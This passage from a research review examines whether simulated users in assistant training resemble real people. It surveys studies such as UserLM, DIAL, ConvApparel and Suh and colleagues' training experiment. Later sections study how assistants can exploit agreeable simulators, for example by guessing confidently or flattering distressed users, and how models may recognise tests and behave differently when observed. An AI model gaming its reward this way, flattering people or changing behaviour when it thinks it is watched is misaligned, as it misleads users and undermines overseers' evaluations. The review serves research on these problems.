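That is plausible, because UserLM spread its request over several turns and rephrased it, as people do. But it also conveyed only about 76% of the information the task required, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and far more often added demands that weren't in the task (43.8% against 1.1%), such as telling the assistant not to use Python's built-in min and max functions. The 17-point drop therefore combines failures caused by realistic vagueness with failures caused by the simulator leaving out something essential.

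This experiment included no human users, so we don't know what GPT-4o would have scored with them. The lower score alone doesn't show that the simulator was realistic, because one that typed random letters would lower it even further. The comparison on τ-bench does include people, and the agent succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised user models than with the human participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it used nearly twice as many names and reference numbers per turn as people did.

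These results are consistent with UserLM's good performance in RealSim. Its training intents were short and general, like the one-line tasks in RealSim, whereas τ-bench supplies a detailed brief with constraints. A trained user model can be realistic in conversations like those it learned from and poor in others, so developers have to test it on the kind of dialogue they want to generate.

### Why a better assistant need not be a better simulator

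A model playing a user tends to fall back on its training as an assistant, so better assistant training can strengthen the habits it has to suppress in that role. Real users leave things out, put little effort into wording, and stick to their own goal when the assistant suggests another.

Several results fit this explanation. GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role about twice as often as the stronger GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues also found that user models predicted people's messages better when trained from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than when trained from a finished assistant. Among the models trained from assistants, the one with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 27.25, worse than the 18.45 of the one with 1 billion. Making UserLM larger improved its results on every test, so size itself isn't the obstacle.

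But more capable models do simulate some aspects of users better. In RealSim, GPT-5.2 resembled people more closely than GPT-4o mini did in emotion, feedback and the purpose of its messages, but less closely in length and personal information. Among the 31 simulators on τ-bench, more capable GPT models tended to resemble people more, but Zhou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between capability and realism in other model families. *AgentPersonaBench* showed that the strongest assistants also follow detailed profiles well, but a profile may leave out the ordinary carelessness and impatience that people show without being told to.

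### Adding a deliberately bad assistant

A realistic simulated user should behave differently when the assistant does. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,146 conversations about buying clothes, in which 897 paid participants talked to one of two shopping assistants. The good assistant was helpful and had a working search, while the bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete information. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and rated how they had felt at each turn. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

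The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One used only a prompt, another was also given three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on the real data. In a test they call counterfactual validation, the researchers gave the two data-driven simulators only conversations with the good assistant, then paired them with the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. *ConvApparel*, a blog post on the same work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), describes the prompted simulator as "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad assistant.

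This is good evidence that a simulator can learn something about unpleasant conversations from data on pleasant ones, though the test included only one kind of bad assistant. The participants also knew they were testing a prototype that might perform poorly, which may have made them more forgiving than ordinary shoppers.

In this comparison, a judge model rated frustration from the transcript alone. Its ratings agreed only weakly with users' own reports (a Kendall correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human observers' ratings matched those reports no better, at 0.12, but agreed much more with the judge's, at 0.49. The test therefore compares how frustrated people and simulators appear, and can miss frustration that users don't express.

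### What a discriminator can and can't detect

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The one in *ConvApparel* was right 99% of the time. *ConvApparel* uses the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the user's side as a human-likeness score, and the simulated conversations averaged 0.004. Most of the evidence was in the wording, since a simple program using only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate.

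All three simulators scored near zero, although the two that used real data were much closer to people on most other statistics. A discriminator can identify simulated users from a single reliable clue, such as a phrase that people never use, which may not affect what an assistant learns. A very low score therefore shows that simulated users differ from people, but not whether the difference matters for training.

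High human-likeness scores can also mislead. Meshi and colleagues trained another discriminator using only the prompted simulator's conversations as the simulated examples. It identified those conversations perfectly, but it gave conversations from the fine-tuned simulator an average human-likeness score of 0.963 and classified 96% of them as human. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations identified all of them as simulated. A high score therefore shows only that the simulator has avoided the faults that the particular discriminator learned to recognise.

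### Training the simulator to fool its detector

*DIAL* uses a discriminator to improve the simulator and trains a new discriminator after each improvement. Zhu and colleagues developed it with data from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, whose users had agreed to let their conversations be used for research.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. The resulting users were much more realistic than prompted ones, who agreed with the chatbot too readily and were hardly ever aggressive. But long training also made them repeat common phrases. To correct this, each round of *DIAL* takes four steps:

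1. The simulator generates conversations, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. After every user message, it estimates the probability that the conversation is real.
2. The program finds the two user messages in a conversation that did most to give the simulator away, and the simulator writes eight alternatives to each.
3. The discriminator scores the alternatives. The program pairs the best one with a message that looked simulated, keeping only pairs in which the better message raised the estimate and the worse one lowered it.
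4. Preference tuning on these pairs updates the simulator.

The score of a message is the change it causes in the discriminator's log-odds:

r_t = log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) − log( p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}) )

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after user message t, that the conversation is real. If one message lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, it scores −1.25. Unlike a reward for consistency, this reward doesn't penalise a simulated user for changing their mind if real users do so in similar circumstances.

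The table shows three rounds. Detection is the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. In the human test, guessing would give 50%. The last two columns compare the chatbot's failures, such as unempathetic replies, in conversations with simulated users and with real users, across 14 versions of the chatbot.

| Simulator | Detection, turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Human judges correct | Correlation of failure rates | Difference in kinds of failure |
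|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 24.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 67% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After round 1 | 5.5 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 64% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 8.2 | 34.7 | 51.3 | 56% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After round 3 | 5.5 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 55% | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The detection columns show that after three rounds, the discriminator could barely distinguish simulated users from real ones by their opening messages, but by turn 10 it had found a pattern. A simulator can therefore pass a test on single messages and still be detectable over a whole conversation, which matters most to developers who want long dialogues.

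Detection fell sharply, and the drop can't be explained by testing a new simulator with an old discriminator, because each figure comes from a discriminator trained on that version of the simulator. But every discriminator was the same kind of 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,600 conversations. A larger model trained on more data might find differences that these missed.

The human test is less conclusive. Four members of the team judged 25 pairs for each simulator, 100 in all. With so few pairs, the drop from 67% to 55% could be due to chance, and 55% is compatible with guessing. The judges knew the simulators' habits, which made them harder to fool than strangers, but they had only two minutes for each pair.

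Predicting the chatbot's failures is closer to what a developer needs. A correlation of 0.82 means that versions that failed more with real users also tended to fail more with simulated ones. With only 14 versions, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94, so the ranking of the simulators is uncertain. The failures are also uncertain, because GPT-5 identified them and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged.

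Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned simulator, without *DIAL*, would have predicted the result of a real experiment in which a change meant to reduce the chatbot's failures had increased them. They report that simulated and real failure rates moved in the same direction for all three models they tried, but their figures show this for only two. For the third, failures rose from 1.78% to 2.13% in simulation but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% with real users. The change with real users was not statistically significant.

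The simulator is also given information that wouldn't exist for a new dialogue. Its hidden context includes the real user's history and a summary of the session it is imitating, so it doesn't have to invent where a conversation about grief or work might go. As with the profiles in *SimulatorArena* and the intents in UserLM's perplexity test, the results measure how well the simulator re-creates a known conversation. They may overstate how realistic it would be when playing an invented person.

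### Whose behaviour the data represent

Each of these comparisons uses some group of people as the standard. WildChat's users came from 192 countries, but UserLM was trained only on their English conversations. People who agree to publish their chats may also keep private troubles out of them. For RealSim, Liu and colleagues used the subset of WildChat with toxic conversations removed, so their real users are probably calmer than the full range of people an assistant meets. A simulator that closely matches these users could still give an assistant no practice with abuse.

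The data also become outdated, because people change what they ask of an assistant as they learn what it can do, and early ChatGPT users had weaker models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may not represent current use. New data can be collected with the same procedure as the old, as *Controllable User Simulation* did when it repeated the *ConvApparel* procedure for a second dataset. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate conversations to improve a simulator and to test it, which would avoid the overlap that favoured UserLM in RealSim.

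The largest gap in the evidence for long dialogues is that most of it comes from short conversations. UserLM's 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 examples, which works out at about two user messages per conversation. Training also cut off everything beyond 2,048 tokens, a limit that a dialogue with 200-token messages and 400-token replies would pass in its fourth exchange. The conversations in *ConvApparel* average fewer than four turns and those in *SimulatorArena* seven or eight, while RealSim stopped every simulation after ten. *DIAL* used longer sessions, but they all came from one mental health service, and the transcripts are not public.

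A model that has only seen how people open a conversation has little evidence of how someone behaves at turn 30, after an hour of help or frustration. A developer who wants realistic 40-turn dialogues would need to compare them with real ones of similar length. The developer would also need to compare early and late turns separately, because a good overall score could come almost entirely from the early turns.

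## What the assistant fails to learn from unrealistic users

Most simulators differ measurably from people, but a difference matters for training only if it changes what the assistant learns. The argument that it does has three premises: the simulator determines which situations the assistant encounters in training, role-playing simulators produce a narrow range of situations, and skills learned within that range weaken outside it. If all three are true, distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use) will make the assistant do worse with people than its training scores suggest.

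The simulator's control over situations follows almost by definition. In the notation of the generation loop, the probability of a conversation is:

P(conversation) = Π_t π(u_t | h_t, c) × p(a_t | h_t, u_t)

The assistant contributes only the factors p, so replacing the simulator π changes the histories it sees, even if its weights stay the same. This effect grows with conversation length. Suppose that at each turn a person has a 5% chance of writing something the simulator never would. About 23% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such message, compared with about 87% of 40-turn conversations (1 − 0.95^40). Every later reply in those conversations would respond to a history that training didn't cover.

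There is good evidence that simulated users behave within a narrower range than people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with people who had talked to the same models about the same subjects. On a ten-point scale for sycophancy, people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. People's conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but simulated conversations on that subject varied little. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its character with distressed users would therefore get little variety in the conversations that matter most for that goal.

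The narrow range of simulated users is also easier for the assistant to handle. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, had the same GPT-5.5 agent serve human and simulated customers on τ-bench. It succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer.

It is harder to establish whether skills weaken outside the training range, because researchers must train assistants with different simulators and then test them with people.

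### One assistant, four simulators

Suh, Raj and colleagues ran that experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B, each with a different user simulator. All the simulators were built from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- Basic role-play: a prompted model writes every user message from a general intent.
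- Role-play with a real opening: the first message comes from a real user in WildChat, and the prompted model writes the rest.
- Role-play with personas: the prompt includes a randomly chosen description, such as an instruction to be impatient.
- Trained user model: the researchers fine-tuned the model on real users' messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues built UserLM.

The rest of the training was the same for every copy. Two judge models, which could see the user's hidden intent, scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated five conversations from each starting point and raised the probability of the assistant's replies from those that scored above the group's average. Each run produced roughly 100,000 conversations of at most five user messages each.

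In the study with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns of conversation. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the one they preferred, and continued from it. If neither assistant were better, each would be chosen 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
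|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained user model against initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained user model against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with basic role-play therefore gave people no detectable benefit, while using the trained user model gave a modest but clear one. Participants often described the assistant trained with the user model as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They often described the responses of the assistant trained with role-play as stiff and full of bullet points.

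This is the best evidence that an unrealistic simulator can waste training, but it covers only the simplest kind of role-play. Participants never talked to the assistants trained with personas or real openings. The study also doesn't show how either assistant would handle a whole conversation alone, since both continued from whichever reply the participant chose. If one assistant began to lose its character, the other's replies could help it recover.

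### How much better prompts and larger simulators help

Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant receives the conversation history and writes one reply. Three judge models that were not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against initial assistant |
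|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained user model | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Role-play with personas achieved about 63% of the trained user model's gain in requirements met, while basic role-play achieved 24%. Better prompting is therefore worth the effort for a developer who has no real conversations to train on. But the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings, with a margin of 2.8 points, so it was not reliably better. Starting from a real message may help as much as describing an invented person.

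Using a larger model to play the user didn't reliably help. With personas, assistants trained against Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, neither a statistically significant change from the original 57.7%. Assistants did improve with larger trained user models, meeting 60.7% of requirements with a 7-billion-parameter model, 61.5% with a 14-billion one and 64.8% with a 32-billion one, although only the last increase was clearly larger than chance. This is probably because larger models learn more from examples of real users, but without those examples only play the cooperative user more fluently.

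The choice of simulator also mattered more for some tasks than others. Compared with basic role-play, the trained user model raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends on solving the problem, while open-ended tasks depend on adapting to the user. Keeping a stable character seems closer to the open-ended tasks, but nobody has tested whether the simulator matters as much for it.

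WildBench gives the trained user model an advantage because both draw on conversations from WildChat users. The study with people doesn't have that overlap and still favours the trained user model, so the overlap can't explain the whole result.

The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, using the same judges and algorithm, by having it write single replies to real conversation histories. It met 61.0% of the requirements and was about level with the assistant trained with the trained user model, winning 49.3% of comparisons against it. It also beat every assistant trained with role-play. This weakens the case for using a simulator, although the test suits single-reply training because both involve answering a fixed history. Even so, a developer with real conversations should probably train on them directly before generating role-played ones.

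### Changing the user at test time

Testing an assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training shows how much of its improvement depends on the simulator that was. Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with all the simulators above and a second trained user model, which was built from newer WildChat conversations and hadn't been used to train any of the assistants. Scores are the judges' ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

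| User in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained user model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
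| Second trained user model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The table is best read along the rows, because some users are harder to satisfy than others. The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 20.0 points over the initial assistant when tested with its training partner, but only 11.9 with the second trained user model. The assistant trained with the user model gained 21.6 points with its training partner and 21.7 with the unfamiliar one.

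The basic version of the assistant trained with role-play kept about 60% of its gain with an unfamiliar user, so the paper's conclusion that such assistants fail to generalise is too strong for this table. However, the same judges also supplied the reward in training, so some of the remaining gain may come from the assistant having learned to please them. This would fit with the fact that people saw no improvement in that assistant.

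For long dialogues, the change over turns is the most relevant result. The researchers measured the gap between two assistants as:

Δ_t(u) = r̄_t(trained with user model, u) − r̄_t(trained with real openings, u)

Here r̄_t is the average score in conversations of t turns with the simulator u. When u was the role-playing simulator with a real opening, the gap stayed roughly flat. When u was the trained user model, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with role-play fell faster, so the gap grew. In the study with people, the advantage of the assistant trained with the user model also tended to grow over the turns, but the per-turn results are too uncertain to establish a trend.

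The argument predicts a growing gap, because each unfamiliar message leads to a less familiar history. But the test used the simulator that one of the two assistants had trained with, which favours that assistant. The test also ended at five turns, so a developer can't tell from it whether the gap would keep growing, level off or shrink by turn 40.

### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment's main assistant has 3 billion parameters. A repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same ranking, but current commercial assistants are far more capable and may adapt better to unfamiliar users. Each combination of simulator and assistant had only one reported training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. All the conversations were in English, and the people did only writing tasks. Most importantly for developers interested in character, the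 experiment didn't measure whether the assistant kept the same values and manner throughout a conversation.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference when they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several 4-billion-parameter simulators and tested it on WildBench.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Suh and colleagues | Naous and colleagues |
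|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 28.8 |
| Basic role-play | 36.1 | – |
| Role-play with a real opening | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Trained user model | 42.9 | 40.6 |

The scores are percentages of requirements met, and the two studies used different judges, so only the gains are comparable. With a real opening, role-play achieved 46% of the trained user model's gain in the first study and 93% in the second. The 0.8-point difference in the second study is about as large as the variation from sampling replies. A more elaborate user model, which writes private thoughts and a rating of the assistant before each message, brought the score to 41.1.

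Both studies rank the simulators in the same order, but only the first found a large gap between them. The second rewarded each turn separately and used a different judge, smaller simulators and different training data. Any of these differences could have helped the assistant learn from role-playing users, so a developer can't assume that role-play usually produces a gap as large as the one in the first study.

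Evidence from software agents is more favourable to trained simulators. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, their own simulator. They tested both agents with nine other simulators across eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. Its average lead was 3.4 points both with the five prompted general-purpose models and with the four specialised simulators. If realism alone explained the benefit, the lead would probably be larger with the specialised simulators, which were built to resemble people. Training with more varied and difficult users may have helped instead. The researchers didn't test either agent with people.

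Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that meeting difficult users isn't always enough. They trained agents for shopping and booking tasks, and made some users less informative by randomly deleting sentences from their replies, without changing the users' goals or knowledge. An agent trained with fully informative users succeeded in 53.9% of shopping tasks with such users, but in only 41.2% when about 40% of the user's sentences were missing.

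That drop supports the claim that skills weaken outside the training range. Training with uninformative users didn't fix the problem. An agent trained this way succeeded in 39.2% of the same difficult tasks, and it also did worse than the original agent with fully informative users, at 47.1%. In booking tasks with uninformative users, the two agents performed almost equally, at 74.6% and 74.8%. Prompting an agent to ask for missing information made it ask five times as often, but any improvement in its success rate was within noise.

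A different way of assigning credit helped. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. The training method then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. This raised the success rate of a 2-billion-parameter agent from 72.0% to 76.8% on booking tasks with uninformative users. An assistant may therefore learn little from a realistic user unless the reward distinguishes the replies that helped from those that didn't.

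These results weaken the assumption that an assistant automatically becomes good at whatever its training contains. They don't refute the case for realistic users, because random deletions are more like a bad phone line than a reluctant person.

### Rare conversations

A perfectly faithful simulator would produce mostly ordinary conversations, because most people ask ordinary questions and leave. It would produce too few crisis conversations for an assistant to learn to stay steady with someone in crisis.

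Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CompanionBench*, when they built a simulator to test companion chatbots. In their tens of thousands of real conversations, users disclosed something deeply personal in response to good support in only 2.28% of turns. At that rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 such turns would need about 44,000 user turns, or 2,200 conversations with 20 user turns each.

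The figure depends partly on the chatbots in the data. People who receive mediocre replies have little reason to confide, so a simulator that copies them may stay guarded even with a much better assistant. Suh and colleagues warn of the same problem in training. As the assistant changes, it produces conversation histories the user model has never seen, and the simulated user's reactions become less reliable, even if the simulator is faithful to the old conversations.

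*CompanionBench* fine-tunes its simulator on both real and synthetic conversations. The simulator learns from the real conversations how people write and how they react to ordinary replies. The synthetic ones add users who open up after good support and users who withdraw after bad support from a deliberately weak chatbot.

Each simulated user also has a hidden disclosure gate, a set of rules about what they will reveal. Information lies at three depths, and the chatbot has to earn access to the deeper ones. Lecturing, judging or rushing the user closes the gate quickly, and trust takes longer to rebuild. In one example, a woman is frightened of her approaching marriage. She says more if the chatbot recognises her fear of losing control of her life, but withdraws if it cheerfully calls her fear normal and predicts a happy marriage, even though that reply sounds warmer.

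The gate makes the difficult moments depend on what the chatbot wrote, whereas a script fixes their timing in advance. The simulator discloses differently after good support than after bad support, and fine-tuning raised a measure of this difference from 0.20 to 0.66. This shows that the simulator follows the gate, which the researchers based on psychological theories of disclosure, but not that people open up under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues used the simulator to compare 28 chatbots, not to train an assistant.

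The conflict between realism and rare cases becomes smaller if a developer separates two quantities:

P(conversation) = Σ_s P(s) × P(conversation | s)

Here s is a situation, such as a user confiding something for the first time. P(s) is how often it occurs, and P(conversation | s) describes how people behave when it does. A developer can deliberately make the population of simulated users unrepresentative, for example by raising a situation from 2% of the training data to 20%, and still try to make the users' behaviour within that situation realistic.

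In MIMESIS, which follows a similar approach, Phan and colleagues identified 13 difficult behaviours in conversations whose users had reported their private thoughts. These include judging the assistant by unstated criteria, gradually changing the goal, and refusing to clarify. They trained the simulator to produce each behaviour on request, rewarding the behaviour itself, natural wording and suitable timing. They also cite earlier work in which handwritten instructions led simulators to exaggerate, which is a risk for any developer who relies on prompting alone to simulate a difficult user.

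Rare situations provide little data for checking P(conversation | s). If real conversations contain few people who confide and then feel betrayed, nobody can say with confidence how a simulated one should react at turn 30. Developers can still use such simulated conversations to teach narrow skills. Pressure-Tune's simple scripted objections, for example, made small models much better at resisting wrong answers. Realism matters more when the assistant has to recognise whether a user needs that response at all. A sensible training set would therefore combine realistic ordinary conversations with extra difficult ones, though no study has found the right proportion.

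### Exploiting the simulator's habits

Distribution shift leaves gaps in what the assistant has practised. Reinforcement learning can also teach it a bad habit if the simulator rewards something that people wouldn't. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of simulated users who agree with the assistant's errors, so the assistant earns approval without completing the task.

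Suppose the tired nurse asks when her landlord must return her deposit. The assistant can guess, and will be right half the time, or it can ask where she lives and then give the right answer. The reward is 1 if she accepts the answer, minus 0.1 for the extra question. The acceptance rates in this example are invented:

| User | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for asking first |
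|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable simulated user | 95% | 90% | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| Real user | 95% | 40% | 0.675 | 0.85 |

The simulated user makes guessing the better policy, so training will strengthen the assistant's tendency to guess. More conversations with the same simulator make the problem worse, because the assistant gets better at guessing confidently. Similarly, a simulated user who always calms down after a compliment could teach an assistant to flatter distressed people.

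Suh and colleagues cite earlier work finding that models trained on simulated users' feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive. But a drop in an assistant's score when its simulated user changes isn't a clean measure of exploitation. In the cross-simulator table, the assistant trained with basic role-play may have exploited the simulator it trained with, or it may just have lacked practice with vague or demanding users. To tell these apart, a developer would need to find a specific behaviour that raises the reward with one simulator and makes the answer worse by an independent standard.

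Letting the simulator grade the assistant could increase the risk. The elaborate user model from Naous and colleagues rates every reply. Using those ratings as the reward cut the computation by more than half, and the assistant did as well on WildBench as one trained with a separate judge. But the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with real users' ratings in *SimulatorArena*. That is better than the 0.24 of a prompted model of the same size, but the assistant could still learn to write replies that the simulator rates higher than people would. The benchmark result suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in that experiment, which used short conversations and one small assistant.

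Developers can make exploitation harder by training with several simulators and keeping another for testing only. They can also start each simulated conversation from a real history and simulate just a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. But as with *CollabLLM*'s short window, the reward doesn't account for what happens later, a limitation that Suh and colleagues acknowledge. When a task has a checkable result, the reward can leave out the user's approval. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to use software tools, counts a task as successful only if the final state of a database matches a target, but an assistant's character has no such target.

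### Recognising simulated users

An assistant might also learn to behave well only when a user seems simulated. This differs from exploiting the simulator, because the behaviour in training could be what the developer wants. The problem would appear when a person wrote in a different style and the assistant reverted to its earlier behaviour.

Many conversations contain cues that the user is simulated. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue based on the same user profile, and they identified general-purpose simulators in over 98% of cases. With a simulator trained on whole conversations, their accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing. *SWE-Together* (2026) found that annotators couldn't reliably recognise simulated users in coding sessions and mistook them for the real user in 46% of judgments. The cues therefore depend on the simulator and the task. The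 judges in both tests were human, and a language model may notice patterns that people miss.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, gives indirect evidence. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reviews studies in which leading models often recognised tests, and notes that models may behave differently when they think someone is watching. It distinguishes awareness caused by an unrealistic simulation from awareness caused by the task. A message that urges an assistant to blackmail someone may look like a test even if it sounds human, and the same could be true of a scripted crisis. More realistic simulated users would then remove only some of the signs that reveal a test.

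Researchers have several ways to separate these causes. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts tasks from real use into a test environment, so only the surroundings change. It records whether models bring up being tested on their own, and separately whether they can identify tests when asked. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions with simulated turns. A judge compares both the original session and its continuation with other real sessions, which shows how much realism is lost in the simulated part.

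Models seem less likely to recognise a test when the conversation history is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes an approach in which researchers took the opening part of real conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in ordinary use. But this method has no simulated user after the real history ends, so it doesn't show that a long simulated conversation would remain as convincing.

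All of this evidence comes from tests of finished models. The test environments often include simulated files, tools and company instructions, so a model may recognise those rather than the user. None of the studies trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested whether it recognised them and behaved differently as a result. Recognition could explain the results from Suh and colleagues, but a lack of practice explains them just as well.

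It is still plausible that the assistant recognises simulated users during training, because the reward applies only to histories written by the simulator. If every such history has the same polished style, "stay calm when criticised" and "stay calm when criticised in polished prose" earn the same reward. The assistant can learn the narrower rule without any belief about who is writing. Whether it learns the broader one depends on how it generalises.

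A developer could test this by taking real conversations and rewriting the user's messages in the simulator's style without changing their content. The assistant would answer both versions before and after training, and a judge would score how well it kept its character. The measure would be:

D = (S_sim,after − S_sim,before) − (S_real,after − S_real,before)

S is the average score for each style of writing. If both scores start at 60, and training raises them to 90 for the simulator's style and 70 for the real one, D is 20. The assistant would then have learned a skill that depends partly on wording real users don't use. A positive D wouldn't show that the assistant knew the user was simulated. Remarks about a fake user in its written reasoning would be stronger evidence that it knew, but their absence would prove little, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.
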